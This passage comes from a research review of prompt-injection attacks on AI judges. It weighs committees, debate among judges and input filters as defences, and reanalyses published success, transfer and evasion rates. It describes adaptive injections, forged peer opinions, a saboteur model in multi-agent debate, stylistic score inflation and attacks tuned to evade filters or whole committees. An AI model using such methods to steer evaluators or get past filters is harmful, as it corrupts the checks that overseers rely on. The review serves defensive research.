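In fact, no pattern of errors among these five judges could produce a rate as low as 26.8% on two-way verdicts. Their rates add up to 2.93, so the attack steers 2.93 judges on average. It steers at most five judges when it wins the vote and at most two when it loses. If x is the share of attempts that win, then

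5x + 2(1 − x) ≥ 2.93

which means that x is at least 0.31. To get that low, the attack would have to steer all five judges every time it won and exactly two every time it lost. Chance could explain the last few points between 31% and 26.8%, but so convenient a pattern is very unlikely.

Maloyan acknowledges in the thesis that Condorcet's theorem does not cover this result, because the attack steers the open models more than half the time. He suggests that mixing architectures makes the judges' errors less correlated. But removing all correlation only makes the judges independent, which gives 66% for these five. To do better, the judges would have to fail on different texts more often than they would by chance.

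A change in the measure of success could explain much of the gap. Maloyan and Namiot also report how often each attack changed a judge's verdict, and these rates are lower than the success rates. For the adaptive search, they range from 24.1% for Claude-3-Opus to 53.7% for Gemma-3-27B. The table repeats the calculation for independent judges with both sets of rates.

| Attack | Reported for the committee of five | Calculated from success rates | Calculated from verdict-change rates | Claude-3-Opus alone, verdict-change rate |
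|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.7% | 49% | 15% | 16.9% |
| Rare words | 15.3% | 33% | 10% | 14.8% |
| Disguised command | 22.5% | 55% | 19% | 20.3% |
| Adaptive search | 26.8% | 66% | 27% | 24.1% |

The reported committee rates are close to those predicted from verdict-change rates. They are slightly higher for the first three attacks, as would be expected if the judges' errors were modestly correlated. If the committee results count only changed verdicts, they should be compared with the last column. In that case, the committee of five would be no safer than Claude-3-Opus alone, and the committee of seven would be safer by about five points.

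This reading is uncertain because the calculation treats the verdict-change rates as shares of all attacks, while the paper describes them as applying to "successful attacks". If they are shares of only the successful attacks, independent voting would give about 8% for the adaptive search, and the match would be a coincidence.

Several other differences could also have lowered the committee rates:

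- **The median.** Most judges can raise a grade by two points without the median rising that much. Suppose five judges would give 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and an injection adds two points to the lowest three grades. The median rises only from 6 to 7, so the attack fails the two-point test. The committee has limited the damage here, but the attacker still gains a point.
- **The target of the search.** The thesis describes the adaptive search as running against one model. If the researchers tuned each text on one member of the committee, the other members' single-judge rates are too high for this calculation. This cannot explain the gap for the other attacks, which used fixed texts.
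- **The attacker's access.** The single-judge rates seem to combine attacks by content authors with attacks on the judge's own instructions. The adaptive search succeeded 53.2% of the time for content authors and 68.5% with access to the instructions, and its average over the five judges was 58.6%. The committee results do not specify the attacker.

The reported figures may be correct, but the calculations show that readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from voting. Readers could work this out from a record of each judge's vote on each item.

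### Committee size and membership

The attack success rate also fell faster with committee size than voting alone would predict. Three independent, equally vulnerable judges would give the reported rate of 39.4% if the adaptive search steered each of them about 43% of the time. Five such judges would give 37% and seven would give 35%, but the reported rates are 26.8% and 19.3%. The larger committees may therefore have done better because their added members were harder to attack, not because they had more votes.

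The paper gives no individual results for seven models listed in its appendix, including Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. If all seven were on the largest committee, readers cannot calculate how that committee would have performed if its members had voted independently.

The 60% agreement rule adds another uncertainty. A 4–3 vote falls short of 60%, and the paper does not explain how the researchers counted such votes. Counting them all as failed attacks would by itself cut the attack success rate for the seven equal judges above from 35% to 13%. In the thesis's procedure, the committee still returns the majority verdict and flags the text for a person to check, so an attack that wins 4–3 would succeed unless the reviewer caught it.

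The evidence for mixing architectures is also weak. The mixed committee of three did about 7 to 9 points better than the "same architecture" committee of three. But only two of the seven listed models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-4B, are from the same family, so it is unclear which three models formed the second committee. Three copies of one open model would have given identical verdicts, because the researchers used settings that remove randomness. Without knowing the members, we can't tell how much of the gain came from diversity and how much from stronger judges. Maloyan writes in the thesis that measuring the effect of diversity requires a separate study.

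Maloyan and Namiot do not describe an attack optimised against a whole committee. An adaptive attacker would look for text that steers a majority of the members, even if it worked less well on any single member. Testing each candidate text on seven judges would take 7,000 calls instead of 1,000, which is feasible for many attackers. The reported 19.3% is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

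The thesis also reports a real deployment at Viasat, a satellite communications company, where a judge ranks recommendations. A committee of GPT-4, Claude-3-Opus and Llama 3 decides by majority vote. In the company's internal tests, the attack success rate fell by 42 points and the delay rose by no more than 15%. The thesis gives neither the starting rate nor the data. Viasat also began filtering user reviews before they reached the judges, so the committee may not account for the whole drop.

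### Replications and newer judges

The committee figures have been repeated without further tests. Al Masoud and colleagues cite them in their 2026 survey and call committees the strongest mitigation identified in that work. Li and colleagues tested eight defences in RobustJudge, but none was a committee.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the setup. In the committee study, the plain command succeeded 60.1% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B. In the pairwise tests by Maloyan and colleagues, handwritten injections changed only about 5% of verdicts by judges of similar size. An operator therefore cannot assume that the 10% to 19% range will hold for a different committee.

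The models used as judges have also changed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which researchers added injections to the wrong answers in 300 pairs. A note claiming that someone had verified the answer raised the accuracy of the Claude model Haiku from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because Haiku took the note as evidence against the answer. The small model Qwen3.5-4B was much more vulnerable.

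These were single judges, but if strong judges already count a crude injection against its author, a vote has little left to fix.

Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every tested judge that writes out its answer, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. A vote would help only if the citations changed different verdicts for different judges, and the rates for single judges cannot show whether they did.

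### Requiring every judge to agree

For pass-or-fail decisions, an operator can require a unanimous vote to pass. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a database query only if every judge approves it, and checks their decisions by running the queries. It covers faulty code from language models, not injections, but the same rule would make an attacker's task harder.

If the five judges erred independently, the single-judge rates for the adaptive search imply that it would fool all five about 6% of the time and a majority 66% of the time. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, it would fool all five 42.9% of the time, the same rate as for Claude-3-Opus alone. When every judge must approve the work, adding a weak judge never makes it easier to pass bad work, whereas under majority voting it can.

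Requiring unanimous approval rejects more good work by honest authors. If each of five judges independently approves good work 90% of the time, all five approve only 59% of good submissions. Unanimity therefore makes most sense when a person can review the rejected work, or when passing bad work is much more harmful than rejecting good work.

### Judges that discuss before voting

The judges in all the committees above work separately. Other systems let judges discuss the texts first, partly because discussion can improve accuracy. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a debate method whose scores correlated with human judgements about 10% to 16% better than those of a single model.

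*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) uses a common arrangement in which a judge gives a verdict and a critic reads it and argues for a different one. They continue for several rounds, and the judge's last verdict is final. There is no vote, so if an injection steers the judge, the critic has to persuade the judge to change its verdict, even though the critic has read the same injection.

Discussion could make a committee more or less resistant to injection. A judge that noticed the injection might point it out to one that had missed it. But a judge steered by the injection might repeat its claims in its own words, and the other judges would then see only another judge's opinion, with no suspicious command for them or a filter to detect. No known experiment tests an injected submission on a committee whose judges discuss it, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

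Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, studied three models that answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. They told one model to argue for a wrong answer throughout, and took the majority's answer as final. The table shows the change in the majority's accuracy, in percentage points, from the first round to the last.

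| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The saboteur's wrong vote already counts in the first round, so the losses measure the harm that discussion added. For every model except GPT-4o, an immediate vote would have been more accurate on all four subjects. The saboteur mostly failed to sway GPT-4o, whose agreement with it fell during the discussion. But when the researchers generated several arguments and had the saboteur use the most persuasive one, GPT-4o's result on common misconceptions went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5. Adding models or rounds helped little.

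A judge steered by injected text may be less dangerous than this saboteur, because it might change its answer when challenged, while the researchers reminded the saboteur after every round to keep its position. But every judge on a committee would have read the injected text, and the honest models in this experiment had read none.

Models also differ in how readily they change their votes. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated a criminal jury with no attacker. GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run. Llama-4-Scout jurors changed two on average, and six when the researchers told them to keep an open mind. An instruction meant to improve discussion might therefore also make judges easier to mislead, though there were only three runs per condition. Of the 18 runs with these two models, 17 ended without a verdict.

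### Checking a colleague's opinion

In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) tested a panel of seven recent models from different companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions about images. Before some verdicts, each judge received a short, confident and false statement about the image, presented as another panel member's independent view.

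The forged statements overturned 35.4% of correct verdicts on one dataset and 33.2% on another. Rates for individual judges ranged from 17.1% to 47.9%. Genuine mistakes by other panel members overturned fewer, 23.6% and 12.5%, perhaps because they were stated less concisely and confidently. In a separate test, telling a judge that a statement was a colleague's instead of its own made no measurable difference.

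This attacker needs access to the messages between judges, which someone submitting text for judgment does not normally have. The result is still relevant to injections, because a judge steered by injected text could send the other judges a false statement without anyone tampering with the messages. It is unknown whether such a statement would be as persuasive as a forged one.

Shu also tested a defence. Before seeing the candidate answers, each judge answers a question about the image on the point where the candidates disagree. The system later checks any quoted opinion against the majority of the other judges' earlier answers. If the two conflict, it discards the opinion and uses the verdict the judge gave without it. The check blocked 84.9% of the forged statements and wrongly discarded 4.9% of correct statements from real colleagues. It cut the net loss of accuracy from 20.3 points to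 0.5.

Having judges record their answers before they see the submissions could also help against injections. The recorded answer cannot follow a command in a submission unless the injection has influenced the question the judge receives. The method suits tasks with facts that judges can establish in advance, such as the content of an image or the solution to a maths problem. For an essay, the judges have little to record before they read it.

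## Measurements of whether different judges fail on the same texts

A committee helps only if its members make their mistakes on different texts. Researchers have measured how often language models are wrong together, but almost always on texts that contain no attack, where the mistakes are ordinary errors of judgement. On such texts, nine judges from seven model families were about as useful as two independent judges. Studies of attacks usually report transfer rates instead, which are weaker evidence about shared failures than they seem.

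### The effective number of votes

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports the most detailed measurement. Kohli scored each judge on each item, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation φ between two judges' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% by chance. At φ = 0.391, the average over Kohli's pairs on the main dataset, both would be wrong on about 19%.

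To see what this does to a committee, suppose that k judges all have the same error rate q, so that each record has variance v = q(1 − q), and that every pair has correlation φ. The share of judges that are wrong on an item then has variance

(v / k) · [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The factor v/k is the variance for independent judges, and the bracket shows how much shared errors increase it. A committee of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which has the same form as in RoPoLL's theorem:

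n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Seven judges at φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.391) = 7 / 3.346, or about 2.1 independent judges. Five are equivalent to 1.95 and nine to 2.18, so the last four add less than a quarter of an independent judge. The limit is 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested nine judges on four datasets. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, come from a collection in which 100 people labelled every item, and the most common label counts as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. In the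 fourth dataset, RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot answers, which is the closest of these tasks to what judges normally do. Each test used 1,000 items.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Committee accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
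| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last column come from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for easy, medium and hard items, then drew each judge's vote independently. Operators who rely on Condorcet's theorem would expect this kind of accuracy, but the real committee fell well short of it on every dataset.

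On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If the judges were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent judges, the error rate for unanimous answers would have been about 0.02%. Accepting unanimous verdicts without review is therefore much riskier than it would be with nine independent judges.

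Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and for 22 of them fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label. But ambiguity does not explain the overall result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the committee was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, whose labels do not depend on annotator votes, gave the lowest figure.

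Another possible explanation is that the same items are hard for all the judges. In Kohli's simulation, this shared difficulty accounts for only 7% of the MNLI shortfall. However, the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagree, and an item can be hard for language models without being hard for people. The explanation matters little to an operator, because the committee gets those items wrong either way.

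Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours people because the correct labels came from the same annotators.

### Mixing companies and weighting votes

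Operators often choose judges from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. In Kohli's data, this helped very little. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564).

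A group made up of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 of a typical group of seven. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items. The least similar pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.161, so operators can exploit differences between judges, but they have to measure them first. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 to 300 labelled items, a number many operators could collect.

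More complex ways of combining the votes also recovered little accuracy. On MNLI, giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though this method used the correct labels to set the weights. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI, Dawid-Skene had the best result of the stable methods, closing 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

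Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract another independent opinion from such judges is a little too strong. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so the correct answer was usually among the votes, but the methods could not identify which judge was right. A method that relied on different judges for different kinds of text might do better, though it would need a lot of labelled data. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised MNLI accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

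### Larger surveys of shared errors

Two earlier studies covered many more models, but the models mostly took tests instead of judging other texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

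Kohli's correlation, φ, shows whether two judges are wrong on the same items, while Kim and colleagues' measure shows whether they then give the same wrong answer. Both matter when a committee chooses among several labels, because the correct answer can still get the most votes if the wrong votes are split. Only φ matters when the committee compares two texts, because there is only one wrong answer and two judges who are both wrong always agree.

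Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict agreement on errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the accuracy effect was about 5 points, similar to the effect of a shared company or architecture. Choosing the most accurate judges could therefore undo some of the benefit of choosing judges from different companies.

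Their third dataset is closer to judging. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs by hand. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because an error here is the model's rating minus the human one. If the human rater is too harsh on a CV, both models appear too generous. This raises the correlation even if the models' own mistakes are unrelated.

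Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the simplest case, with two possible answers, c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two judges that are each 80% accurate would match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items by chance. If they match on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. When the two error rates are equal, as here, κ equals φ. The full version also uses the probability a model gives to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

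Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind that operators use as judges. Goel and colleagues warn that it could undermine committees of judges, though their judging experiments used one judge at a time.

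Those experiments show how a judge can favour a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake, even when no text has been injected. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the members of a committee resemble one another, they will tend to accept the same wrong answers.

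### Other committees

Later studies mostly agree that a committee provides far fewer independent votes than it has members, but they disagree on whether using one still helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that check product data for online shops. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet the committee was more accurate than any single member. Model family also mattered more in this study: the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Using different prompts for the same model added little.

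Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent votes. Repeated votes by MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706. The paper's statistical model, which used the measured correlation instead of assuming independent votes, predicted committee accuracy to within two percentage points.

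Strong judges seem to gain least from voting. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible committees of three drawn from the five best small models. The best committee scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether language models could correct Jev, a different kind of judge called a decision model. On 83 items where Jev was confident and wrong, the median answer of three strong language models matched Jev's wrong answer 82 times. When such different systems all disagree with the label, some of the labels may themselves be wrong, so 82 out of 83 probably overstates how often the systems share a real mistake.

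The main counter-evidence comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), which altered chains of reasoning and asked three judges to find the faults. Few alterations got past all three judges, and the paper estimates that combining them could raise detection above 98%. That figure is for a committee that raises an alarm when any member does, which is much easier than getting a majority to agree. Such a committee also raises every member's false alarms, and one judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, found faults in 29.6% of the unaltered chains. Still, the result suggests that judges' failures overlap less when they look for a specific planted fault than when they interpret ambiguous sentences.

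### Attacks that transfer between judges

None of the measurements above involves an injection. The nearest equivalent for attacks is the transfer rate, which is how often an attack that succeeded on one judge also succeeds on another. Maloyan and Namiot measured it across five judges, two proprietary (GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus) and three open. The table shows the transfer rates beside the average success rate of direct attacks on the target models.

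| From and to | Plain command, transfer | Plain command, direct | Adaptive search, transfer | Adaptive search, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | 62.6% | 61.4% | 58.3% | 68.1% |
| Open to proprietary | 28.7% | 31.1% | 35.2% | 44.3% |
| Proprietary to open | 45.3% | 61.4% | 52.1% | 68.1% |
| Proprietary to proprietary | 25.2% | 31.1% | 31.8% | 44.3% |

A comparison with the direct rates suggests that transfer rates between open models are high because these models fail often. The high transfer rates are not evidence that the models fail on the same submissions, although Maloyan and Namiot conclude from them that the attacks exploit weaknesses the models have in common. The plain command is the same for every judge, so its transfer rate shows how often a second judge fails on a submission where the first one failed. If the two judges' failures were unrelated, this rate would equal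 the second judge's ordinary failure rate, and between open models it almost does. The two rates also nearly match for the other two fixed attacks, with 50.5% against 50.6% for the one that uses rare words and 61.0% against 61.0% for the disguised command.

These figures are too rough to establish that the failures are independent. The share of submissions that fool both an open and a proprietary judge should be the same whether it is calculated from the open judge's failures or the proprietary judge's. But for the plain command, the two calculations give about 18% and 14%. Counting all attacks instead of only the successful ones would also produce the near-perfect match between open models, though it would not explain the low transfer rate from proprietary to open models.

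Even if these open models failed independently, a committee of them would not stop the attack, because the plain command steers each model more than half the time, and majority voting then helps the attacker.

The adaptive search tunes each text to one judge. Texts tuned on an open model succeeded 35.2% of the time against proprietary judges, compared with 44.3% for texts tuned on those judges directly, so an attacker without access to the real judge kept about four-fifths of the success rate. The drop in success from tuning on a different model was small for JudgeDeceiver but often large for Raina and colleagues' short phrases on summaries.

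Even exact transfer rates between pairs of judges would not give the success rate against a committee. Suppose a committee consists of one open model and two proprietary ones, and an attacker has a text that steers the open model. To win a majority vote, the attacker needs to steer only one of the other two. If each of those fails 35.2% of the time, the attack succeeds 58% of the time when their failures are independent, but only 35.2% of the time when they always fail together, so in this case shared failures between the proprietary judges help the defender.

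When two judges both have high failure rates, they must fail on some of the same texts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted one nearly empty answer as correct in up to 60% to 90% of cases. Two judges that each accept it 60% of the time must both accept it on at least 20% of the questions, and at 90% the minimum is 80%. At lower rates, overlap can't be inferred from each judge's separate rate. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), invented reports of progress added 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed, but the two judges could have passed largely the same tasks or largely different ones.

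### Shared and separate tastes in style

The study of style by Yang and colleagues shows in more detail what judges have in common. Their program chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as adding length, formatting or emoji. Some edits change more than style, including one that adds an invented citation and another that can claim earlier evaluators approved of the answer.

The targets were o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. On factual questions, the attack raised the grade by at least one point out of nine in about 96% of cases under absolute scoring. In pairwise comparison, it turned the verdict in the attacker's favour in 70% of cases on one benchmark and 77% on the other. A single rewrite for clarity had the same effect in 64% to 70% of cases under absolute scoring and 33% to 54% under pairwise comparison. Anyone can therefore get much of the gain by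 asking a language model to polish an answer.

The researchers measured 18 features of the edited answers and estimated how changes in each feature affected each judge's score. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. They differed on other features, such as special characters, which Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised.

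The researchers then showed the finished answer from each successful attack to the other judges, counting a success if a judge graded it higher than the original answer. Transfer rates were low. Answers tuned on Qwen3-235B worked comparatively well on other judges, but answers tuned on other judges seldom worked on Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers trained their models on text from influential models such as Qwen3-235B, which passed on its preferences, but this explanation was not tested.

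Attacks transfer poorly between judges even though the judges all favour length and italics, probably because each finished answer combines several edits, and some that raise one judge's score can lower another's. This helps protect a committee if the attacker can practise on only one of its members. It may help much less if the attacker can practise on several, because the search could then keep only the edits that raise all of their scores, such as added length and italics.

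Another result suggests such a search would not be difficult. When the program chose its edits at random but still kept the versions that scored highest, it succeeded almost as often, in 91% to 95% of cases on factual questions under absolute scoring and 65% to 69% in comparisons. Attackers may not need to learn which edits raise a particular judge's scores if they can try many versions and see the results.

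The attacks also raised some judges' scores more than others. In a test of automated paper review, the average score rose from 5.28 to 7.44 with Gemini-2.5-Flash but only from 7.43 to 7.67 with o3-mini. If a single text could raise all five judges' scores by the amounts reported, their median would rise from about 6.0 to 7.6. But Yang and colleagues attacked each judge separately, so these results do not show that such a text exists.

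### From shared mistakes to shared failures under attack

Kohli's two effective votes do not show how a committee would perform under attack, because ordinary mistakes and obeyed injections can have different causes. A judge may misread a sentence because of a gap in its knowledge or a habit learned from training data it shares with other judges. It obeys an injection because it treats part of the submission as an instruction. Developers can train a model to resist injections without correcting its other mistakes. The correlation of 0.603 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore does not show that an injection that steers one will steer the other, and a low correlation would not show that the two are safe together.

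Researchers could test whether judges that share honest mistakes also change their verdicts on the same injected texts. They would show every judge the same submissions with and without the same injection, and record which verdicts changed. For each pair of judges, they would then compare φ for the changed verdicts with φ for the honest mistakes. If pairs that share more honest mistakes also share more changed verdicts, operators could use ordinary labelled texts to choose committee members likely to resist different attacks.

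No known study has made this comparison for judges. The closest result concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open models, jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models that represent text in similar ways. Some of the data needed for judges may already exist, since Maloyan and Namiot ran three fixed attacks against all five of their judges. Each judge's verdict on each item, before and after each attack, would be enough to calculate the correlations.

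Researchers should also report how many judges each injection steers, because the average correlation alone does not determine whether a committee helps. In the earlier example of a common cause, 15% of injections steer every judge, and each judge is steered 25% of the time overall. In a second invented pool, 39% of injections steer each judge independently about 65% of the time, and the rest never steer any judge, so each judge is again steered about 25% of the time. Both pools have φ ≈ 0.53, so in both cases seven judges are equivalent to about 1.7 effective votes. But the attacker wins a majority of the seven about 15% of the time with the first pool and 31% with the second. The committee is therefore safer than a single judge against the first pool and less safe against the second.

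## Comparison with input filters, under fixed and adaptive attacks

Committees and pairwise comparison change how judges reach a verdict, whereas input filters screen submissions before a judge reads them or change how the prompt presents the submissions. Filters stop many fixed attacks, which attackers prepare without regard to the defence, but they also reject or misgrade a lot of honest work. Attackers who know about a filter usually get past it. They have also beaten pairwise comparison, but no known study has tested an attack tuned to a whole committee.

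### How the filters work

A perplexity check flags text that a language model finds unusually surprising, because phrases from a computer search often read like nonsense. Raina and colleagues measure surprise as

−(1/|x|) · log P(x)

where |x| is the length of the text in tokens and P(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Some checks score short windows of text separately, so that a long, ordinary essay cannot hide a few strange words.

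Phrase matching searches for the wording of common injected commands and flags or removes it. A trained detector is a separate model that learned from examples to tell attacks from ordinary text. Maloyan and Namiot used a small one trained on 10,000 examples. An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a submission contains an attack.

Prompt delimiters mark where the submission begins and ends, so the judge can tell it from the instructions. Re-tokenization splits words into different tokens than usual, which breaks up sequences that depend on exact tokens.

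### Detecting universal phrases

Raina and colleagues tried a perplexity check on their own attack phrases, with Mistral-7B measuring the surprise. Half of the test texts contained a phrase. They report F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that really contain an attack, with recall R, the share of attacked texts that the check flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

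These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every text in this test would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The weakest result, for a two-word phrase aimed at overall summary quality, is barely better. In that case the check flagged 98.8% of the attacked summaries, but its precision of 53.9% implies that it also flagged roughly 85% of the clean ones.

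In the best result, the check caught 85.1% of the attacked texts and flagged about 23% of the clean ones. Even with these rates, the check would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an attack, it catches eight or nine of them but also flags about 230 submissions from honest authors. A stricter threshold would flag fewer clean submissions but miss more attacks.

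Four-word phrases were easier to detect than two-word phrases in all four settings. (The paper's table seems to show one exception, but the F1 of 0.82 printed there is wrong, since the precision and recall beside it give 0.74.) An attacker who lengthens a phrase to make it stronger therefore also makes it easier to detect. A perplexity check should have much more difficulty detecting flattery and stylistic edits, because they are fluent text.

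### Evasion rates and committee results

Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters on their four attacks. The table shows evasion rates, the share of attacks that each filter failed to flag. The last row is the combined rate, calculated as if the filters missed attacks independently.

| Filter | Plain command | Rare words | Disguised command | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 45.3% | 38.2% | 52.7% | 58.4% |
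| Phrase matching | 32.1% | 42.5% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| Trained detector | 39.8% | 45.6% | 61.2% | 67.5% |
| All three combined | 18.5% | 22.3% | 35.6% | 42.1% |
| Combined, if independent | 5.8% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

Single filters missed 32% to 68% of attacks, and the combination missed 19% to 42%. The combination missed many more attacks than three independent filters would have, so the filters tended to miss the same attacks, just as judges tend to make the same mistakes. The phrase filter missed nearly a third of plain commands, although one of its published patterns matches the command that the paper prints, so the tests presumably used other wordings as well.

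Maloyan and Namiot conclude that committees of five to seven models outperform all the other defences. Against the adaptive search, for example, they compare a rate of 19.3% for seven judges with 42.1% for the combined filters. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, lists both figures in one table as attack success rates. But 42.1% is the share of attacks that evade the filters, and those attacks still have to steer the judge to succeed.

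A fairer comparison multiplies the evasion rate by the judge's attack success rate. The table shows this product for Claude-3-Opus, assuming that attacks that evade the filters are as likely to steer the judge as any others.

| Attack | Claude-3-Opus alone | Claude-3-Opus behind all three filters (calculated) | Committee of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 29.8% | 5.5% | 12.4% |
| Rare words | 25.3% | 5.6% | 10.2% |
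| Disguised command | 38.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive search | 42.9% | 18.1% | 19.3% |

On these figures, one strong judge behind three lightweight filters does at least as well as seven judges without filters. The assumption may be wrong in either direction. For example, the bluntest commands could be both the easiest to detect and the most effective, in which case the filters would help more than the table suggests. Maloyan and Namiot recommend using filters and committees together. The same calculation for seven judges behind the filters gives about 8% for the adaptive search.

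Two gaps limit what an operator can conclude from these results. The evasion rates are reported without the rate at which the filters flag honest texts, so the filters may have caught some attacks only because they flag too much. The adaptive search also adapted only to the judge. According to the thesis, it favoured texts that steered the judge and stayed close in meaning to the original, and neither source describes it as using feedback from the filters.

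### Effects on honest submissions

In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for eight defences on machine translation. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded and how much of the judge's normal usefulness remained. The first row is derived from the reductions they report.

| Defence | Attack success | Normal usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
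| Perplexity check | 27.7% | 43.3% |
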